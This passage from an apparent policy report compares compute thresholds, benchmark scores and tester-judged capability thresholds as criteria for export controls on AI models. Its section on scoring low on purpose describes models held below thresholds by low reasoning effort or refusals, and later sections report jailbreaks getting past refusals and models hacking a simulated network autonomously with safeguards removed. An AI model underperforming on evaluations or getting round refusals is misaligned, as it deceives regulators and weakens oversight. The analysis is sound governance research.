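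Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements made after the main training run would rarely let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators lower thresholds about tenfold as a safety margin. A hundredfold saving exceeds that margin. Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission. He and his co-authors accept that the link between compute in the main training run and ability has weakened, and add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

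### Distillation and further training

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs less compute because the teacher has already done the compute-intensive learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch might then take 10²⁵. Neither American nor European law made clear whether the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total.

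A foreign developer might distill a model using only paid online access to the teacher. The teacher's weights would never leave the country, so an entry like 4E091 would not apply, even though the developer had gained much of the teacher's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for the tenfold reduction in training compute when they assess a student. But regulators can do this only if they know the developer used distillation, and a developer that copied a rival's model has good reason to hide it.

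A developer can also train a small model, enlarge it and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Even with the smallest saving, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch would take fewer than 10²⁶.

Further training on a particular subject can change a model's abilities a lot while adding little to its training compute. Heim and Koessler found that it usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They recommend leaving it out of the compute total, because developers modify models so often that they would have to report constantly. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

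Further training usually does not make a model much better overall, but it can greatly improve one skill, as it did with hacking when Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. An official who looked only at the compute used in the main training run would have treated the two models as the same.

### Small specialised models

A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins needs far less training compute than a general-purpose model, partly because it has much less to learn. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and they note that data quality matters much more for such tools.

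To deal with this, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold and that several others came within a factor of ten. None of them seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

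The word "mainly" also left a gap, because a developer could keep biological sequences just below half of the training data, and the model would be subject only to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and a protein-focused version of Llama, that can work with biological sequences even though they weren't trained mainly on them.

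Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Researchers have published little on how models' abilities in biology grow with compute, and a threshold low enough to cover the dangerous tools would probably also cover many harmless ones.

Military models can be even smaller. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200. They also describe a dataset from China for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Existing entries for "specially designed" software can cover some of these systems, but not a protein model that drug companies also use.

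### Which operations count?

Two honest developers could report different training compute figures for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to run another model that writes some of the training text, 7 × 10²⁵ for the main training run, and 2 × 10²⁵ for further training. The total could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁵ to 10.5 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on whether the rule counts the text generation and further training as well as the main run.

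| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run only | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Main run and further training | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Both, plus the generation of training text | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Heim and Koessler recommend the narrowest count, because the scaling research describes only the main run, while the preamble to the EU AI Act recommends the broadest. For a model as large as this one, the choice makes no difference in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower, but it would determine whether an American or Chinese developer needed a licence. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's weights, with a list of exceptions.

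Hooker raises a similar question about models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which is whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. The invented model B has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. With active parameters, the standard formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If an official mistakenly used all 2 trillion, the result would be 2.4 × 10²⁶, forty times as much. A regulator can settle this by specifying that only operations the computers performed count. Every part of the model still contributes to that total, because different tokens pass through different parts.

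Systems that combine several models are harder to assess by training compute. A company could train ten models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each and have them work together on every answer. Together the models would have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but each would be well below 10²⁶, and Hooker notes that existing policies do not specify whether to add up the operations.

Authorities also have to rely on the developer to report the figure accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, reports that American and European rules relied on self-reported compute and that no authority had set up an independent technical check. Cloud companies could provide one, as Heim and Koessler hope, but only for training on their chips. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over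 many separate sites. No single cloud company would then see the whole run.

### How many models cross each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. They extrapolated the total compute developers would use, then divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in earlier years.

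| Date | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, estimated count | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2026, median forecast | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |

Their 90% range for the end of 2028 is wide, from 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and from 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result, about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its most ambitious one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030.

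The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to check. In November 2026, Epoch AI's public list contained 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be, but its newest entries dated from around mid-2025. The list therefore matches the forecasts' starting point and can't be used to test the figure of 77.

A more recent list would have the same weakness in its data. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models. None of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so outside estimates for the companies whose models matter most are mostly guesses.

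The number of models that a compute threshold covers has become a political issue in the United States. On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised a draft federal safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

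"Most" is probably an exaggeration, since many startups build on other companies' models and never do a large training run. But the forecasts and prices support his general point. If chips have kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the price of 10²⁵ operations had fallen from $7 million in 2024 to a little over $3 million by the time he wrote, which a well-funded startup can afford.

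Lawmakers can protect small companies by adding a cost condition to a compute threshold. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied to newly trained models only if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. This makes sense when the purpose is to limit paperwork, but it would be a strange exemption in an export control, because the size of the company that trained a model doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

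Another solution is to let the threshold move. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶.

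A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable by releasing older models from control, whether or not they have become less dangerous. American officials did the same with computers in the 1990s. To keep controlling models with a given ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and the number of models above it would then grow even faster than these forecasts suggest. An exporter would also struggle to apply a relative threshold, because it would need to know the size of a competitor's largest training run, which may be secret.

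### A reason to look more closely, or a reason to refuse?

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as its threshold, and that choosing well would require predicting the scale at which dangerous abilities appear, which researchers do poorly.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute is related to loss, loss to ability, and ability to risk, but each link is imperfect. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and the errors were independent. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.5, and differences in compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

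But they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, compute should only be used to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Testers would then examine those models, and the results would determine what the developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports this view, observing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

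The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Mythos Preview, which alarmed its developer, was larger than the company's previous models, which supports Heim and Koessler's view, while the biological tools support Hooker's. Both sides would add other measures to compute, but Hooker would add them now, and Heim and Koessler would add them as the link between compute and capability weakens.

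A crude threshold does little harm when it leads only to a report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a registration rule covers the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. The paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government restricts how developers may release a model. Hyperdimensional similarly accepts thresholds for getting leading developers to talk to the government, but expects them to fail in any rule that imposes real burdens.

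Both kinds of mistake do more harm under a licence requirement than under a reporting rule. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to wait for official permission before sending the weights to a foreign data centre, and may need permission again for the next destination and for foreign engineers on its own staff. A reporting rule would require one notification. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the weights can go abroad unexamined, and designating the model later will not bring them back. Under a reporting rule, officials who learn of the danger can usually still order tests or safeguards.

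*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) rules out using compute to set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. A licence requirement sets a similar condition, because it forbids the export until an official approves it.

Supporters of 4E091 could answer that a licence requirement is also only a first selection. The reviewing official can then consider what the model does, just as an official considers who is buying a steel bar. This makes compute more defensible as a trigger for licences than Hooker's criticism suggests. But such a review depends on the authority having people who can test a model quickly, and it does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

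Heim and Koessler also allow for stricter rules when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. That was true of the 10²⁶ threshold in early 2025, when only two public models exceeded it. If the forecasts are right, it stopped being true during 2026.

### Compute against the four tests

Compute does best on the first test, which is whether the exporter knows the value before transfer. Other measures can't be taken until training is well under way or finished. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main run. A developer could therefore apply for a licence before its foreign engineers had access to the trained weights. Without a licence, that access might be illegal under the rules on deemed exports. The law would have to define which operations count.

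The second test is stability after transfer. The buyer cannot undo the original training, but can make the model more capable with a small amount of further training or much more computation per answer. The exporter's figure still correctly records the compute used by the developer, but the model may now perform like one with a hundred times more training. The nuclear list addresses a similar problem with frequency changers by also controlling the software that unlocks them. No such entry is possible here, because the methods are public and the buyer needs only ordinary chips.

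A developer that games a compute threshold by training less gives up substantial capability, but one that can learn from a stronger model gives up much less. Compute is still harder to game than the parameter count in China's draft.

The fourth test is how closely the parameter is tied to the danger. Training compute separates today's leading general-purpose models from much weaker ones, but it does not distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at translation if both were trained with the same amount of compute, and it misses most biological tools. The connection also weakens over time because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. By contrast, a centrifuge rotor needs steel of the same strength to spin at a given speed as it did thirty years ago.

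## Can a benchmark score or ranking decide which models are controlled?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. The score depends on what the finished model can do, while training compute only describes what went into it. If better algorithms let a small model write exploits as well as a much larger one, a threshold score on a test of exploit writing would cover both. It would also cover a small model trained specially for attack, which compute thresholds miss.

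A benchmark also lets drafters set a numerical threshold, as they are used to doing. An entry might cover any model that solves at least 60% of 200 named hacking tasks, much as the nuclear list covers maraging steel above a set strength. China's draft catalogue gave percentages for agents but no set of tasks, which a benchmark would supply.

### Benchmarks in American and European rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

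The order does not require an export licence for models with this label. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can find out whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. It also states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order is still an official attempt to identify dangerous models by their test scores.

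The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers a frontier model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

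Companies read the framework's final text at a meeting in early August, where officials did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) later reported that the companies had since relied largely on memory. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that officials have considered extending it to open models.

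Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. If that is right, the classified score already matters almost as much as an entry on a control list would.

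The EU AI Act gives benchmarks a smaller role. When the European Commission considers designating a model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold as a systemic risk, its criteria include benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do. Officials can look at how many tasks the model performs without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Act names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, so these criteria can guide officials, but an exporter could not use them to determine whether its model was covered.

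### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows unusually clearly how much a score depends on the test setup, meaning the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways.

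ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and an adapted one. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
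| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored higher in the adapted setup with no reasoning than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. At any threshold between 63% and 96%, the same weights would be controlled or uncontrolled depending on the software used with them.

The setup can even change which model comes first. On the list in ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two November posts by Zvi Mowshowitz.

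The Decoder reported that OpenAI had argued earlier, about a weaker model, that benchmarks always measure the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare developers, and now publishes both figures. The higher figure is more relevant to export control because a buyer can use whatever software works best.

The MTCR's drafters could base a rocket's range on its most favourable flight because engineers can calculate that flight from physics, but nobody can calculate which setup will get the best score from a model. A list entry could specify one setup so that every laboratory gets the same score, but that score might be far below what a buyer achieves with another setup.

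### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which must pass tests the model has not seen. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and developers widely used it to show progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February.

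OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so they rejected working fixes.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can solve those only by luck or by having seen the answers, the highest score it can reach without either is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A list entry with a threshold of 85% would therefore have looked only slightly higher than the best existing score, but would mostly have caught models that had memorised answers.

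Some models had certainly memorised parts of the test. OpenAI found that models from three developers could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one problem when given only its identification number. The problems came from public code that developers also use for training.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the errors could lower or raise a score.

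A fixed score threshold can still work after models reach the top of a test. If 60% on some test really marked a dangerous level of skill, a model scoring 99% would still be above the line. Rankings become less useful, because they need differences between models. On ARC Prize's list, for example, ten entries share a score of 98.5% on the oldest of its three tests. Memorised answers make fixed thresholds less reliable too, because they put models that lack the skill above the line.

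Benchmark scores can also rise faster than control lists change. In the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best result rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September, while Wassenaar members meet once a year to change their list.

### What an average hides

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two computer security tests, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A 50% threshold would have covered the model on ExploitBench but not on ExploitGym, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of number.

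General scores average over much more varied abilities, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked each question six times.

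They calculated several different scores from the same six answers. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. If four of those six answers are drawn at random, at least one is certain to be correct, and the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies together the all-four-correct chances for the four questions in a family.

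The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score. These gaps are probably larger than they would be on a random set of easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong.

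A list entry would have to state which kind of score counts. A score that counts at least one success in several tries suits hacking, because a failed attempt is easy to retry. Chemical synthesis is harder to retry, so a stricter score suits it better.

Because models' abilities are uneven, a general ability score is also a poor guide to any single danger. In Kelly and colleagues' results, three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture can still be very good at hacking, and an average over both skills would understate the danger from its hacking.

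### Scoring low on purpose

Developers now want high benchmark scores because customers read them. If a high score on one test meant waiting for a licence, developers would want a low score on that test and high scores on the others.

A model could get a low score without anyone being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra's result in ARC Prize's standard setup fell from 62.7% to 17.5% when it ran at low reasoning effort, and a buyer can turn the effort back up. Refusals also lower scores. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the strict score because it sometimes refused harmless questions. A model trained to refuse hacking requests might score close to zero on a hacking test even if it is able to hack, so testers would need a version that does not refuse.

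Moonshot's cuts to the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro actually made the model somewhat worse at hacking. A control that pushed developers to make similar cuts would achieve part of its purpose, even if they cut only enough to get under the threshold.

Developers also influence which tests people take seriously. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, since leaked answers can inflate rivals' scores. OpenAI's evidence against the test was still good. But if a benchmark decided who needed a licence, every company above the threshold would have a reason to look for flaws in it, while few below would.

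### Rankings and the global top ten

Regulators can avoid outdated thresholds by comparing models with each other, as China's draft does when it restricts models in the global top ten. The American framework's "state of the art" is also relative. The Center for American Progress calls the idea of a frontier model "a moving relative benchmark".

An invented example shows how controlling models by rank can go wrong. In March, Model K ranks ninth in the world and solves 60 of 100 fixed hacking tasks. Model L solves 75 but ranks fourteenth because it is mediocre at most other things. Between March and September, developers release four new models that all rank above K. One of them, Model M, is good at most things but solves only 40 of the tasks.

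| Model | Hacking tasks solved | Rank in March | Licence needed? | Rank in September | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 60 | 9 | Yes | 13 | No |
| L | 75 | 14 | No | 18 | No |
| M | 40 | Not yet released | – | 8 | Yes |

K's weights have not changed, and it still solves 60 tasks, but its developer can now export it freely. M needs a licence although it is the least capable of the three at hacking, and L, the most capable, never needs one. If the developers of three higher-ranked models withdrew them in October, K would move up to tenth and need a licence again, which its developer could neither predict nor prevent.

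Real rankings change about this fast. Claude Opus 5 joined ARC Prize's list on 24 July 2026 with 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score of any model added since early June. By 20 November, eight entries ranked above it. Part of this change came from the adapted setup, which raised at least some of the newer scores.

The scores on either side of the boundary are also very close. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen ranks tenth with a strict score of 68.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks eleventh with 67.6%. The margin of error on each score is more than seven points. If refusals and other missing answers counted as correct, the two models would swap places.

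A top-ten rule must also define what counts as one model. In that study, OpenAI holds five of the top ten places and Google holds four, partly because each company sells several versions. A developer could push an older model out of the top ten by releasing a few more variants of its best model.

Relative rules have some merit in computer security, because once better models are widely available, defenders can use them to find and fix the flaws that K would have found. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and the argument doesn't apply to chemistry, where a working recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous.

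The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a comparison within each company instead. A developer would have to disclose any system at or above its own state of the art, at any stage of development. This rule is easier to apply because the developer doesn't need to know anything about its rivals. But it would cover a weak company's best model and miss a strong company's second-best model, which may be far more dangerous.

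### Secret and public tests

Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so keeping a test secret protects it from what happened to SWE-bench Verified. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on tasks that are at least partly secret, for the same reason. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas.

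When the tasks are dangerous, there is another reason for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of attack skills could help malicious actors judge and improve their own systems.

Control lists depend on exporters being able to classify their own products, and a secret benchmark prevents that. The steel mill can measure its bar and know the same day whether it is controlled, but a developer facing the NSA's benchmark knows neither the tasks nor the threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objecting that the label rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of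 models with strong cyber skills to expect to ask the government whether the label applies.

American exporters can already ask BIS for an official classification when they are unsure about an item, but with a secret test, every developer near the threshold would have to ask about every new version. This would be tolerable if the government answered quickly. Publishing a few sample tasks, as Kelly and colleagues did, would let developers guess in advance whether they needed to ask.

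Outsiders cannot correct a test they cannot read. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine each problem. The company's own experts had missed many of those flaws when they prepared the set, so the NSA's benchmark could easily contain similar ones. Published results would at least let others notice a strange score, but the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings.

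A secret test also has to stay secret while officials use it. If they send the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them. To prevent this, officials would need the weights on their own computers or an agreement that the developer keeps no records. A classified test could hardly go into a multilateral list, because members would have to enforce a threshold that only one of them could measure.

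### Newer, broader and more realistic tests

Officials could replace worn-out tests with new ones every year and keep the new ones private until then. But they would have to adjust the threshold, since scoring 60% on a harder test takes more capability than scoring 60% on the old one. They could do this by running a few reference models on both tests. If the threshold was 60% on the old test, and a model that scored 60% there scored 45% on the new one, 45% would become the new threshold. Officials would have to store copies of the reference models, because developers withdraw old ones. For example, Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could give it the finished exam.

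Combining several tests makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the rule for combining them matters. An average has the weakness already described. If an entry covers models that pass at least one of five tests, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, the entry could flag about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵) if the errors are independent. If it covers only models that pass all five, a developer can avoid control by failing one, as Nvidia did with its A800 chip.

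Realistic tasks help most. Breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish is much closer to the harm than solving a set of puzzles, and a computer can check whether the break-in succeeded. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, instead of ones assembled from old public code. It also found that AI models can help check tests for flaws, which makes regular audits cheaper. In biology and chemistry, there is usually no safe automatic way to check whether a dangerous answer works, so the result depends on specialists' judgement.

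### Benchmark scores against the four tests

An exporter can know a model's benchmark score before transfer if the test is public and the control list entry specifies the setup. But the score is available only after training, which may be too late to apply for a deemed export licence. If the entry uses a ranking instead, the exporter must check again on the day it ships the model, because the model's rank can change as others are released.

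The main weakness of a benchmark score as a control criterion is that it can change after the model is transferred. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, ran the model with its own open-source tools and without changing the weights. It reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's list.

A developer can easily game a score when it chooses the test settings. Gaming is harder when officials run the test themselves, at full effort and on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, but an ordinary licensing office lacks the staff and access to do this.

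A good benchmark, such as a realistic hacking task, is more closely tied to the danger it tests than compute is, but only to that danger. A high hacking score would not show whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, so a list would need a separate entry for each danger. Drafters can write entries only for abilities that somebody has already thought to test.

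## Can a model be controlled by what testers find it can do?

A benchmark entry would fix the tasks and the pass mark in advance. AI companies use a looser method for their own release decisions. They describe a dangerous ability in words, which they call a capability threshold, and testers judge from several kinds of evidence whether a new model has it. A capability threshold lasts longer than a fixed test because testers can replace tasks that become too easy. But an exporter would have to rely on judgement instead of a measured number like the one a steel mill uses, and two competent teams may judge the same model differently.

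### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability as High or, above that, Critical. It rates a model Critical if the model can by itself find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if, given only the goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, as High.

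Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. Analysts at an AI company first ask what stops the gang today. It can already buy stolen passwords and hide its money, but none of its members can work their way through a defended network. The analysts make that missing skill the threshold. Testers then choose tasks that need the skill, from single software flaws to a whole simulated network. To get the model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, they switch off its refusals and give it good tools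 and plenty of time. The company compares the results with the threshold to decide which safeguards the model needs.

Crossing a threshold usually leads to safeguards rather than a ban. When early tests of GPT-6 Astra left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level, the company strengthened the model's refusals. It tested them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still got through. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and still released it, but reserved a version with fewer refusals for approved security professionals.

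These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, so the same finding that lets a company sell online access with precautions might be a good reason to refuse a licence for the weights.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute would serve only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also propose. Capability thresholds would then determine whether a developer must add safety measures before going ahead. A risk threshold directly states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable.

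Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a single plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A very simple risk calculation for an AI model might look like this:

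extra attacks per year = n × p × (r − 1)

Here n is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, p is each group's chance of success without the model, and r is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, so one succeeds every ten years on average. If officials will accept at most one extra success every twenty years, or 0.05 a year, then r must not exceed 1.5. Testers can then look specifically for whether the model improves a group's chances by more than half.

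Nobody knows n or p. If each group's chance were 1%, the same limit would allow an r of only 1.05. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a risk threshold may tempt a company to produce low estimates of risk. An exporter waiting for a licence would have the same temptation.

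### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

The best public evidence of a model crossing a cyber threshold comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range.

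Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike on earlier ranges, the builders didn't leave a weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover a way in that nobody had planned. The times and costs below are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

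| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

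Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that limit the result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, but without passwords. They also had no internet access.

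Suppose a licensing officer receives an application to send GPT-6.2 Astra's weights to a data centre abroad. The model succeeded in all twelve test attempts, which was probably not luck, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. The officer can conclude that anyone with the weights could take over a small, well-built network for a few hundred dollars, at least if they started with a foothold inside it and nobody was monitoring it. AISI warns that a test without safeguards does not describe the public version, but it is the right test for an export of weights because the buyer can also remove the safeguards.

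The officer cannot conclude from the result that the model would get past a bank's security team. The decision on the application also depends on who the buyer is and how well the buyer would protect the weights from theft.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of a simulated network. Models answer written questions about virology very well, but someone making a weapon has to work with cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with this laboratory work.

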